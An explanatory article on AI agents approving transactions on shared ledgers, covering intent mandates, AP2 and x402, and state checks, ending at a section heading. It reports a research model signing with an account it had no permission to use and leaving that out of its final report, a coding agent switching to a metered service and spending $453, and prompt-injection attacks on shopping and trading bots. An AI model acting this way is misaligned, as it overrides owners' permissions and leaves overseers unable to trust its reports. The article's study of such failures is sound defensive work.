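# AI Agents on Shared Ledgers: Checking That an Approved Transaction Is the Right One

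## What a ledger checks and what it leaves open

A ledger is a record of balances, rights and contract data that many parties keep synchronized. The best-known ledgers are blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, where anyone can hold an account and no single institution maintains the record. A ledger's state is everything it records at a given moment. A transaction is a signed request to change that state, such as a payment, a trade, or a new setting for a program stored on the ledger.

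For most of the history of blockchains, people either approved transactions one at a time or wrote scripts that followed fixed rules. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans steps, calls other software and acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The ledger's software checks whether a transaction obeys the rules, but not whether it is the one the principal wanted. When an agent acts alone, no person checks this either. Galaxy, an investment firm that publishes research on digital assets, points out that people have made this second check until now, mostly informally: a trader reads a dashboard, presses a button, signs, and looks afterwards to see whether the result seems right.

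### From request to record

An Ethereum transaction begins as a short message that names a recipient and an amount of ether, the ledger's own currency. It also contains a counter that orders the sender's transactions, a ceiling on the fee, and an optional data field. The sender's wallet software signs the message with a private key, which proves that a holder of the key authorised exactly these bytes. The data field matters when the recipient is a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that changes state when a transaction calls it. According to ethereum.org's guide *Transactions*, the first four bytes of the field select one of the contract's functions and the rest holds the arguments, with each number padded to 32 bytes. A human reader sees only a long string of hexadecimal digits, and engineers call approving it unread "blind signing".

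A companion guide, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, describes what happens to the message next. A node, one of the computers that keep a copy of the ledger, checks that the signature fits the account and that the account holds enough ether. If so, it adds the transaction to its pool of pending ones and passes it on. Validators are operators who have each locked up at least 32 ether, which the network can destroy if they cheat. In each 12-second slot, the network pseudo-randomly picks one validator to propose the next block of transactions. The proposer's software takes transactions from the pool, runs them in order and publishes the block with the resulting change of state. Other nodes run the same transactions again on their own copies, and validators vote for the block only if the results match. Voting is organized into epochs of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. The block is final once validators with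 two-thirds of the locked-up ether have backed the necessary checkpoints. Undoing it would then cost an attacker at least a third of all the locked-up ether.

This procedure separates consensus from execution. In consensus, nodes vote to settle on one list of transactions in one order. Execution then applies the list using a fixed function, which ethereum.org's page on the *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* writes as Y(S, T) = S′, where S is the old state, T the valid transactions, and S′ the new state. The function is deterministic, so the same inputs produce the same balances on every machine. Arbitrum's *State Transition Function*, which documents a ledger built on top of Ethereum, explains that the steps before execution therefore only have to settle the inputs and their order.

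Every test inside the function must give the same result on thousands of machines, both now and whenever someone replays the history. A test can therefore use arithmetic, but it cannot depend on a phone call to the customer or on someone's opinion.

### Where the agents come in

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and sorts the ways of connecting agents to ledgers into five patterns: read-only analysis, drafting and simulating transactions, delegated execution, signing without a human, and teams of agents. For designing checks, it is more useful to ask what the agent does to a transaction, because that determines where its errors end up.

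In the most cautious arrangement, the agent turns a request into a proposed transaction and a person or another program signs it, so a wrong proposal does no harm until one of them signs.

An agent that signs holds a key, or a limited part of the authority that a key gives. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines the field as covering software that can start or materially shape an economic transaction under delegated authority. A simple script with a wallet may therefore qualify, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot without one does not. Signing agents are probably rarer than payment statistics suggest. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found that most of the volume on x402, the most widely used payment standard for agents, does not come from agents.

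Agents can also judge other parties' transactions as approvers. An approver is a person, program or AI model that must consent to a transaction before it executes. On GenLayer, a ledger for contracts that rely on language models and web data, the validators run AI models. One validator proposes a result, the others work out their own and submit encrypted votes, and the proposed result is accepted if a majority agrees. Anyone may then appeal to a new, larger group of validators.

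Of the roles agents play, automatically updating contract settings draws the least attention. Lending services keep price caps and interest-rate rules on the ledger, and some let software adjust these without a new vote each time. On 10 March 2026 one such program, the CAPO Risk Agent, sent its first update to Aave, a lending service on Ethereum. The update concerned the price of wstETH, a token that stands for staked ether and the rewards it has earned. Aave's contract caps that price with a formula that starts from a stored exchange rate and its date, and the stored rate can rise by at most 3% in three days. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), the program sent a date that matched a seven-day-old rate, but the 3% limit blocked the rate itself. The capped price was therefore about 2.85% too low. Loans that had enough collateral appeared to have too little, and the contracts sold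 off roughly $26.6 million of it. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports 34 affected accounts. In its own *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepts responsibility for the update as its operator.

The program was authorized to send that update, and the contract applied its 3% limit as written. The case belongs here by Gong's test, whether or not a language model was involved.

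### A swap with the wrong minimum

In a smaller case, a user asks an agent to swap 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH. USDC is a token that tracks the US dollar, and WETH, or wrapped ether, is a token that represents ether one for one. The agent prepares a transaction for an exchange contract but encodes a minimum of 0.48 WETH. Yao, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* to introduce a validator they built for such errors.

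Contracts store token amounts as whole numbers. USDC has 6 decimal places and WETH has 18, so the transaction offers 1,500,000,000 units of USDC and requires at least 480,000,000,000,000,000 units of WETH in return. The minimum should have been 500,000,000,000,000,000. The user was willing to pay up to 3,000 USDC per WETH, but the transaction allows up to 3,125.

Suppose that prices move before execution and the exchange can pay only 0.49 WETH. With the correct minimum, the contract would cancel the trade and the user would keep the 1,500 USDC, less a fee. With the wrong minimum, the trade goes through at 0.01 WETH below the user's limit. The largest shortfall the wrong minimum permits is 0.02 WETH, which is 60 USDC at the user's limit price, or 4% of the minimum that the user set. If the exchange can pay 0.51 WETH, both versions of the transaction bring the same result and the mistake may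 never be noticed. The wrong minimum still puts the user at risk, because pending transactions are public and traders who watch them can place orders around a swap to push its price towards its limit.

The ledger enforces 0.48. The figure 0.50 appears only in the conversation between the user and the agent, none of which is an input to Y(S, T).

### Four meanings of "valid"

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes four things people may mean when they say that a transaction "went through correctly." Its definitions are for a model of systems where AI validators approve changes, but they apply to ledgers with small adjustments.

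Agreement means that the parties following the protocol all settle on the same decision. In He and Yu's version, no two of them ever accept different certificates for the same place in the log. A certificate is the set of signed approvals that shows that enough approvers consented. Formal validity means that a transaction passes the ledger's mechanical rules, such as signatures, balances and contract conditions. The nearest term in He and Yu is "conventional external validity", which requires a certificate to have enough distinct signers, all approving the same item. Semantic validity means that a transaction is right in meaning, given what the principal wants, the state and the purpose of the contract. Execution safety means that applying the transaction preserves the conditions that must always be true of the application, for instance that a lender's collateral covers its loans.

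None of the first three guarantees the next. For example, an account that holds 1,500 USDC might send two swaps that each spend the full sum. All nodes can agree on the order of the swaps, but the second will still fail because the first has spent the money and the token contract doesn't let an account spend more than it holds.

The swap with a minimum of 0.48 passes every mechanical rule but does not match the request, so a transaction can be formally valid without being semantically valid.

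Suppose a company holds 2,000 USDC, must repay 800 tonight, and has a standing rule that the account always covers the next repayment. Its agent swaps 1,500 USDC for WETH with the correct minimum, exactly as the treasurer asked. If the test of semantic validity covers only the treasurer's request, the swap passes and leaves 500 USDC, too little for the repayment. He and Yu make the general point that semantic validity brings execution safety only when the test includes the condition that matters. A test that included the standing rule would have rejected this swap. But even a transaction that passes such a test may be wrong when it executes, because the state may have changed since the approver examined it.

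### The predicate V(x, s)

He and Yu write semantic validity as a predicate V(x, s), which is 1 when transaction x is right in state s and 0 when it is not. The definition specifies what the checks should determine but not how to compute it, so a working system approximates V with programs, tests, human judgment or human-labelled examples. More than one transaction can be right in the same state. For example, two swaps through different exchanges, both with a minimum of 0.50, can both score 1.

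The symbol s has to cover more than the ledger's data. In He and Yu's model, it can stand for the state or for the wider context of a decision, to which they tie the evidence and policy that approvers work from. In the swap example, a minimum of 0.48 WETH would be fine for a user who had asked for at least 0.45. The transaction's bytes and the ledger's balances are the same in both cases, but V is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so V cannot be computed from the transaction and the ledger's contents alone.

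A transaction x can be wrong in three ways. It can depart from the principal's request, as the swap does. It can defeat the purpose of the contract it changes. Aave's price cap exists to stop inflated prices, and the update of 10 March made it a source of deflated ones. It can also conflict with facts outside the ledger. If the user asks for WETH, the transaction must contain the address of a token contract, and Galaxy found nearly 200 tokens on Ethereum with the name "Wrapped Ether", the symbol WETH and 18 decimal places. A contract's author can choose its name, so people rely on token lists, websites and habit to establish which one counts as wrapped ether. V is 1 only if x is right in all three respects, so a transaction that matches the request exactly still fails if the token is a fake.

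*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model with three functions. The first moves the ledger from one state to the next, the second decides whether an agent has permission to submit a transaction, and the third translates the principal's words into conditions on the state after execution. For the swap, the condition would be that the user's WETH balance has risen by at least 0.50. Separating permission from intent is useful because an agent can have full authority to trade and still make the wrong trade. But the transaction itself still needs to be checked. If a test run of the swap returns 0.505 WETH, the outcome meets the condition and the faulty minimum of 0.48 goes unnoticed.

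### Do blockchains not check validity already?

Ledger nodes can check a transaction wherever the test is a fixed computation. He and Yu describe the usual arrangement, in which a consensus protocol can require a proposal to satisfy some predicate before it is eligible. This works because every node computes the same answer. Nodes can check signatures and balances this way, as well as the exchange contract's comparison of the payout with 0.48. They could also check the payout against 0.50 if the user had signed an order containing that number before the agent became involved. This closes part of the gap, because nobody has to judge the parts of a request that the principal has fixed in numbers beforehand.

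A ledger usually leaves part of an instruction unchecked. In the full version of Yao and colleagues' example, the user also wants at most 0.5% slippage, meaning the shortfall from an expected price. Somebody has to choose which market's price, and at what moment, counts as the expected price. Galaxy gives a harder example, in which an agent is told to maximise yield but avoid excessive risk. A contract can enforce a ceiling on risk once somebody has set one, but setting it takes judgment.

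Nodes cannot each look up outside facts, such as prices, on a website during execution, because they might get different answers and end with different balances. Ledgers therefore rely on oracles, services that record such facts on the ledger so that every node reads the same data. The ledger's rules can establish who signed the data, but not whether it is true.

The nodes could instead consult a language model to make the judgment themselves. Such models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. GenLayer handles this by letting developers define when two outputs count as equivalent, or by having a model decide. Engineers could also try to make a model produce the same answer on every machine. Both approaches lead to agreement, but neither makes the answer right, because the nodes can all agree on the same mistaken judgment. He and Yu prove that approvals cannot guarantee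 V(x, s) = 1 without some further grounding.

The remaining work falls to the approval gate, which is all the checks between a proposed transaction and its execution. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, defined the goal of security as keeping the gap between a user's intention and a system's behaviour as small as possible, as ForkLog (2026) reported. He considers perfect security impossible and recommends overlapping checks, according to crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin offers new crypto security blueprint*. In an approval gate they come in this order:

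1. Record the request, its limits and the agent's authority.
2. Check the state and the outside facts on which the decision rests.
3. Run the exact transaction on a copy of the state to see what it would change.
4. Compare the transaction and its effects with the request and the purpose of the contract.
5. Collect approvals until they reach the quorum, the number that the rules require.
6. Enforce hard limits at execution, with a way to halt or repair what still goes wrong.

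## Recording what the user wants and who may ask for it

The user in the swap example set a limit of 0.50 WETH, but only in a conversation with the agent. An approval gate first turns such a request into a record that programs can later compare with the transaction. The record should capture the principal's intent, meaning what the principal wants the transaction to achieve and within what limits. A mandate is a signed record of this kind that also names the agent and its authority.

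### A record for the swap

A complete record of the swap could look like this. The fee ceiling and the expiry are examples, because the user mentioned neither.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | The user, signing with the key of the account that holds the USDC |
| Agent allowed to act | The holder of one named agent key |
| Action | One swap on Ethereum and nothing else |
| Asset to give | USDC, identified by its contract address |
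| Amount to give | Exactly 1,500 USDC (1,500,000,000 units, 6 decimals) |
| Asset to receive | WETH, identified by its contract address |
| Worst acceptable outcome | 0.50 WETH (500,000,000,000,000,000 units, 18 decimals); otherwise cancel |
| Recipient | The user's own account |
| Highest fee | 0.002 ether |
| Expiry | 10 minutes after signing, or after one successful swap |
| If a term is unclear | Stop and ask the user |

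The user's one-sentence request covers only the action, the names of the two tokens and the two amounts. If the agent silently fills in the other fields the transaction needs, the user never sees those decisions. The software that collects the signature should therefore display every field, including the ones the agent filled in.

The table gives amounts in tokens for the user and in whole units for the contract. A program can confirm that the two figures agree before anyone signs. It can then compare the transaction with the record and catch the faulty minimum, which it could not do if the record gave only "a good price" as the goal.

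Some terms, such as the user's 0.5% slippage limit, need a definition before they can be turned into numbers. Suppose the record defines the expected price as the quote from one named exchange at the moment of signing. The minimum acceptable payout is then 0.50 WETH or 99.5% of the quoted payout, whichever is larger. If the exchange quotes 0.51 WETH, the minimum is 0.50745 WETH. A transaction with a minimum of 0.50 WETH would respect the user's fixed limit but could pay out up to 0.00745 WETH less than the slippage limit allows, or about 22 USDC at the user's limit price. When the quote is below about 0.5025 WETH, the fixed limit is stricter.

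The last row of the table covers anything nobody defined. For example, a user who asks for "ether" may want ether itself or the WETH token. The agent can ask, or apply a default the user approved earlier, but it should not record a guess as the user's choice.

### How AP2 builds a mandate

Several standards now give such records a signed form that merchants and payment companies can verify. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and added support for purchases made in the user's absence. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI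 agents from going rogue* (2026).

An AP2 purchase uses two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies how much the agent may spend and whom it may pay. Either mandate can be open, so that it sets limits without naming a finished purchase, or closed, so that it is tied to one cart. Research on AP2 often uses the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" from version 0.1.

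If the user is present, the merchant signs the finished cart and the user approves closed mandates for it on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from acting as the trusted surface because it treats any agent as a potential attacker.

If the user is absent, the agent works from open mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for buying a pair of sneakers, and the purchase runs as follows:

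1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates for one pair of a named sneaker, from one merchant, for at most $200. They expire after an hour.
2. The trusted surface shows the user these limits, obtains consent and signs. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The merchant signs a checkout for the sneakers at $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the merchant's signed checkout, so neither works for another cart.
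5. The merchant compares the cart with the open checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment credential, such as a digital wallet, compares the amount and payee with the open payment mandate. Each refuses if a limit fails.

AP2 also requires whoever verifies a mandate to treat a limit as failed if they don't recognize its type. The verifier may then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart personally.

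The documentation is still unclear about units. The field for the highest payment takes whole cents, and the sneaker sample correctly uses 20,000 for $200. But the documentation's short example for the same field uses 100.50, which would mean about one dollar. For total budgets, the documentation names a currency but does not say whether the number is in dollars or cents. If one programmer enters $1,000 as 100,000 cents and another's software treats the number as dollars, the agent's budget becomes $100,000.

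AP2's standard fields cannot represent the swap. Amounts need a three-letter currency code from the ISO 4217 list, which includes neither USDC nor WETH. The amount limits also apply only to what the user pays, so none sets a minimum for what the user receives. A developer could define a new type of limit by giving it a name, a format and a rule for evaluating it. The other parties have to refuse the swap until they install that rule, which is safe but prevents the user from making the swap.

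### A comparison with x402

x402 takes a leaner approach. As *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes it, an agent requests something from a web server and the server replies with its payment requirements. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server or an intermediary verifies and settles it.

An x402 signature commits the payer to a payment, while an AP2 mandate records the limits under which the agent may pay. If an agent with a $200 limit tries to pay $230 over x402 alone, the server receives a valid payment and has no mandate to compare it with. Under AP2, the wallet provider would find that $230 exceeds the signed limit and withhold the credential. x402 leaves a weaker record but needs fewer parties and messages, which makes it attractive for payments of a few cents.

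AP2 and x402 can also work together, and AP2's developers publish a sample combining them. *RAILS* (2026) places them in adjacent layers, where AP2 supplies evidence of authority and x402 moves the money, but notes that neither shows whether the seller met its obligation. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped to develop, is closer to AP2 in purpose. It links the card issuer's identity, the user's authorisation and the agent's actions in a chain of evidence for disputes.

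### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate shows that someone with the right key signed its fields and that nobody has changed them since. AP2's chain of signatures also shows that the user's mandate named the agent's key and that the payment belongs to one particular checkout.

A signed mandate does not show that the agent understood the request. The shopping agent drafts the mandates after working out what the user wants, and AP2 does not specify how it should work this out. For purchases in the user's absence, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm. The user therefore has to compare the mandate with what they wanted in the few seconds before approving it. Signed mandates, which AP2's documentation presents as the answer to purchases that an agent "hallucinates", help only if the user notices the error on the screen.

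Suppose the agent writes 0.48 WETH into the mandate itself, and the user approves it without noticing. The agent then prepares a swap with a minimum of 0.48. The signature is valid, the transaction matches the mandate, and any later check that relies on the mandate will pass. This is worse than the original mistake, because the wrong number is now in the record that should be used to catch it. One way to avoid this is to have the user type 1,500 and 0.50 into a form and have ordinary code build the mandate, so that the language model doesn't supply the numbers.

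Security researchers have mostly attacked AP2 at the stage before signing, when the agent gathers information and makes choices. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested version 0.1 with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks changed product rankings and leaked user data, although the tests covered only ten trials of one shopping task. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined how a valid mandate could be reused in a second transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against such reuse.

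For version 0.2, Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker who manipulates the agent's tools, messages or product data can make the agent request a valid signature on the wrong purchase, and so doesn't need to forge a mandate.

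Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often this works. Using small Gemini models, they ran the unmodified sample agent for purchases with the user present and planted text in product listings. In 90% of 50 trials, the agent fetched another user's payment details. In 56% of 50 trials, it produced a signed cart with an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total. The rates started at 32% and 14% and reached these levels in the last of three rounds of rewording, so they apply to a persistent attacker.

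In another 90 trials, the planted text made a false claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, instead of giving an instruction. The agent chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of these trials. The cart matched the merchant's listing in every detail, so comparing them could not reveal the problem. Susceptibility to this trick ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Better models may therefore reduce the risk, but a wallet provider cannot tell from an AP2 signature which model chose the product.

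The sample agent in these tests had left the mandate's limits empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as no restriction. AP2 also ships a sample agent for absent users, which fills in a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to the results of a related experiment. The payee list caught all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum set at the requested price caught all 534 inflated prices. The maximum missed all 597 unrequested extras because they had not raised the total. Mandates can therefore stop many errors if someone fills in limits that address them.

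### Authority and the ability to sign

Anyone who has an account's key can sign for it, even a thief with no authority to do so. Authority is permission for a particular action from someone entitled to give it. An agent may have authority without a key, for example when it drafts payments for a treasurer. Ledger nodes check only the signature, unless session keys or other on-ledger policies add limits to the account. An AP2 mandate records both the agent's key and what the agent may do with it.

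On 26 June 2026, an internal research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family signed for an account it had no permission to use. Its task was to update a prototype trading app and deploy the app's contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Deployment requires a fee in test ether, which has no market value. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free test tokens, the model looked through 362 addresses whose keys were effectively public and found one with enough ether.

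The model's logs show that it considered whether it could use the money and concluded that it could, because the key was public and the tokens were worthless. It signed a transaction with that key and put the contract on the test network. The account paid only the network fee, and no ether went to another wallet, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. The model did not mention the account or the spending in its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September in an audit of earlier runs and described it in October in *Using a funded test cryptocurrency wallet without authorization*.

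The financial harm was close to zero, but the mistake in reasoning would be the same with real money. The model substituted its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission, according to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the instructions allowed the model to deploy contracts if it could not find existing ones. Deployment costs money, and the model had no permitted way to pay for it. A fuller record would name the wallet to use, or state that there is none, and tell the agent to stop and report when funds run out.

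Even that record would not have blocked the transaction, because Sepolia's nodes do not check for one. A mandate constrains an agent only if another party requires it before acting, or if the agent has no other key or route to the ledger. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against live internet access in such cases and extending its monitoring.

The omission matters for auditing because anyone who relied on the model's summary would have believed that the task had gone normally. OpenAI took three months to discover that it had not. Under AP2, the merchant and the payment processor sign receipts for each purchase, so an auditor has evidence from sources other than the agent. On a ledger, the auditor can look up the transactions but has to know which accounts to examine, and in this case OpenAI had not supplied the account.

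### When one bot takes orders from another

In the Bankr case, the uncertainty is about who gave the order. Bankr is an AI trading bot on Base, a ledger built on top of Ethereum. On 19 May 2026 it announced on X that an attacker had gained access to 14 Bankr wallets, that it had temporarily locked its systems, and that it would reimburse all losses. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reproduces the post, which gives no cause. MEXC's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reports that Bankr later attributed the losses to a "sophisticated" social engineering attack, meaning one that works by deception, and estimates the losses at $170,000 or more.

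Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, gives a more specific explanation. He thinks the attacker exploited the trust between Bankr's bot and Grok, xAI's chatbot, to push through transactions that no owner had authorised. He also found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, though the amount lost may differ. His account is plausible because an attacker had exploited the same two bots earlier that month. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that this earlier attacker used an encoded message on X to make them transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a verified wallet.

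If Yu Xian is right, Bankr's software was able to sign and received what looked like a request, but the wallet owners had not requested anything. Strangers can influence Grok's output by writing to it, so a bot that treats this output as an order lets them use the wallet owner's authority.

A gate can prevent this by accepting a request only when the wallet's owner has signed it with a key that no language model can reach. The gate then treats all other text as information, whichever bot or website it comes from. AP2 likewise requires an agent's provider to keep the key for user mandates out of the agent's reach. Filters on the model are a weaker substitute. In tests by Louck and colleagues, Google's consumer assistant rejected a misleading product claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all twelve trials when the assistant fetched it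 from a web page.

Signing requests would not protect against false information. An owner may sign a genuine request to buy the cheapest product in stock, and a merchant can then lie about its stock.

### Fixed mandates or open-ended delegation

The record for the swap is about as precise as a mandate can be. An auditor can later compare each field with the ledger, which leaves little room to dispute what the user allowed. But this precision can defeat the user's purpose. If the exchange offers 0.4999 WETH, the contract cancels the trade over a difference worth 30 cents at the user's limit price, even though the user might have accepted the offer. Some tasks also cannot be specified this way. Nobody can list in advance the trades that will earn a good return over the next month, because they depend on future prices.

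Open-ended delegation handles such tasks, but it can go wrong when the user forgets to mention something. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes telling coding agents to keep working until they had finished their assigned batches. The brief listed prohibitions but did not mention the metered service, which charges for each use, because the user had no plan to use it. When the subscription ran out, an agent wrote a program to continue through the metered service and spent $453 in a day. This is one person's account, but it shows why a list of prohibitions makes a poor mandate, since anything the user leaves out remains allowed. If the mandate lists permissions instead, an omission leads to a question or a delay.

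Asking the user too many questions is also risky, since people who see constant prompts may approve them unread. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. It flagged all 68 carts corrupted by the misleading claims used in the test. In 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule interrupted the user in all 16 cases without a stated budget and in none of the 8 with one. The sample is small, but it is plausible that stating a budget reduces prompts, because the user has already said how much they are willing to spend. However, if a stated budget switches off the confirmation, a merchant can steer the agent towards the most expensive product within that budget, so a more generous budget gives the user less protection.

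Standing permissions also require tracking the total spent across payments. AP2 lets users combine limits, and its documentation gives sample values of $100.50 per payment, one payment a month for twelve months, and $1,000 in total. Twelve full payments would come to $1,206, so the total budget allows only nine, which come to $904.50 and leave $95.50 for a smaller payment. Someone has to keep that running total outside the language model. AP2 forbids the agent to sign overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it lets payment companies choose whether to reject them. A builder who relies on a budget should make that rejection compulsory.

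It makes sense to fix the terms where a mistake would be large or hard to reverse. For the swap, these are the two token addresses, the recipient, the 1,500 USDC amount, the 0.50 WETH minimum and the expiry. The agent can still choose the exchange and wait for a better price within the ten minutes, without asking the user about either.

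## Checking the state on which the decision rests

An approver with a signed record of the swap knows what the user wants, but also needs to know the current state, such as the account's USDC balance and the price of WETH. The approver judges the transaction by a few figures that software fetches, because nobody reads these facts directly from the ledger.

Balances and contract settings usually come from a node queried over the internet through a remote procedure call (RPC) interface, and outside prices come from oracles. Both can be out of date. Chainlink's *wstETH-stETH Exchange Rate* describes an oracle on the Avalanche ledger that publishes a new figure once the rate has moved by 0.5% or a fixed time has passed. A price feed with the same threshold could not enforce the user's 0.5% slippage limit, because the published price can be off by almost 0.5% even when the feed works as designed.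 An approver should therefore check when the price was last updated as well as the price itself.

An approver's view of the state can be out of date, which is at least easy to detect. It can also omit a relevant fact, combine figures that do not belong together, or include an event that never happened. Incidents in February, March and April 2026 illustrate the last three faults, in that order.

### An unrecorded gift of tokens

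In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana ledger. Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and giving it to people who begged for money.

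In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the loss to a crash. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, keeps long-term notes in files, separate from the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to the files and then condenses the older messages. In this case, a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every request that contained the old conversation. Condensing failed too because it requires a working model, so Pash had to start a new session. The files survived, but the agent had never recorded the 52 million tokens in them.

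Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned that it had been giving tokens away, but not how many it already held. A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, saw a balance of 52 million tokens, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the transfer at about $441,000 and reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. The tokens made up 5% of the supply, and there were probably too few buyers to absorb that many at the quoted price.

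The balance that the agent read was correct. It lacked a second balance, from before the purchase, to subtract. At $441,000 for 52.43 million tokens, each token cost about 0.84 cents, so $300 bought roughly 35,700 of them. The calculation should have been:

*amount to send = balance after the purchase − balance before it*

*52,430,000 − 52,394,300 = 35,700 tokens*

Saving the balance in a file would be a weaker fix, because the file is out of date as soon as more tokens arrive. The subtraction also gives the wrong quantity if somebody else sends tokens to the wallet between the two readings, because the agent counts them as part of the purchase. Taking the quantity from the ledger's record of the purchase transaction avoids this error.

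### The decimal explanation

Another widely repeated explanation is that the agent made a decimal error. COIN360 says observers believe the agent confused readable token amounts with the whole-number units that the ledger stores. Cyberscope, a token-auditing site, lists a LOBSTAR token with 6 decimals. If that is the same token, the confusion would have multiplied the amount by a million. The agent would then have meant to send 52.43 tokens, worth 44 cents, which does not fit a gift of about $300.

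An error by a factor of a thousand fits the price much better, although a token with 6 decimals gives no obvious reason for one. The intended gift would have been 52,430 tokens, worth $441 at SolanaFloor's valuation. The agent put the loss at "a quarter million dollars" in a post on X, which implies a lower token price and an intended gift of about $250.

The size of the transfer is better evidence. COIN360 reports that the agent sent its full balance. An error by a fixed factor would match that amount only by coincidence, whereas the mistake Pash describes would produce it exactly. His account is still the main evidence for what happened inside the agent, and SolanaFloor notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The choice between the explanations matters little for someone building a gate, because ordinary code that subtracts the two balances in whole units and passes the result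 straight to the transfer prevents both mistakes.

### A rate and a date that did not match

The update behind the Aave liquidations of 10 March 2026 combined two figures from different moments. Aave's contract calculates the highest rate it will accept for converting wstETH into staked ether as follows:

*highest rate = stored rate + growth per second × seconds since the stored date*

The result makes sense only if the stored rate was the true rate on the stored date. According to Chaos Labs, its program was meant to store 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier, together with that date. But the contract held an old rate of 1.1572, which could rise by only 3% in three days, to 1.1919. The date had no such limit, so the contract stored 1.1919 with the date 3 March. Seven days of growth brought the cap to about 1.1939, while the market rate was about 1.2288, as Rekt's *Aave* reports.

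Aave multiplies the accepted rate by the price of ether to get a dollar price for wstETH. From one block to the next, that price fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 while ether stayed at $2,062.71, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026). Aave calculates each loan's health factor by dividing the value of the collateral, after a safety discount, by the debt. If the health factor falls below 1, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral worth slightly more. The fall in the wstETH price lowered a health factor of 1.02 to about 0.99.

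Within two minutes, liquidators carried out 47 such repayments, paying off $26.6 million of debt and taking collateral that Aave valued at $27.6 million. LlamaRisk puts the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million, of which about $761,000 came from the undervalued collateral and $267,000 from liquidators' bonuses. Chaos Labs' figure of 499 ether comes to the same amount at that day's price. The correct price returned after 4 hours and 8 minutes.

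Either figure in the update could have passed a check on its own. The date was the one the program was designed to use, and 1.1919 was the highest rate the limit allowed. Nobody looked at the two together, because the software executed the update one block after receiving it, without manual review. LlamaRisk points out that comparing the new cap with the current rate would have exposed the fault, since the cap has to exceed the rate and 1.1939 is less than 1.2288. LlamaRisk also notes that outsiders cannot inspect the program that calculates these updates, so they could check only its output.

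Chaos Labs explained, in reply to questions, that the gap had grown large because the stored rate was more than a year old. Closing a 6.1% gap under the 3% limit takes at least three updates over six days. Chaos Labs now plans to calculate a date that suits whatever rate the limit allows. With a stored rate of 1.1919, the formula needed a date about four months back to produce the intended cap of roughly 1.23. A simpler safeguard is for the contract to accept the new rate and date together or reject both.

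### A transfer that never took place

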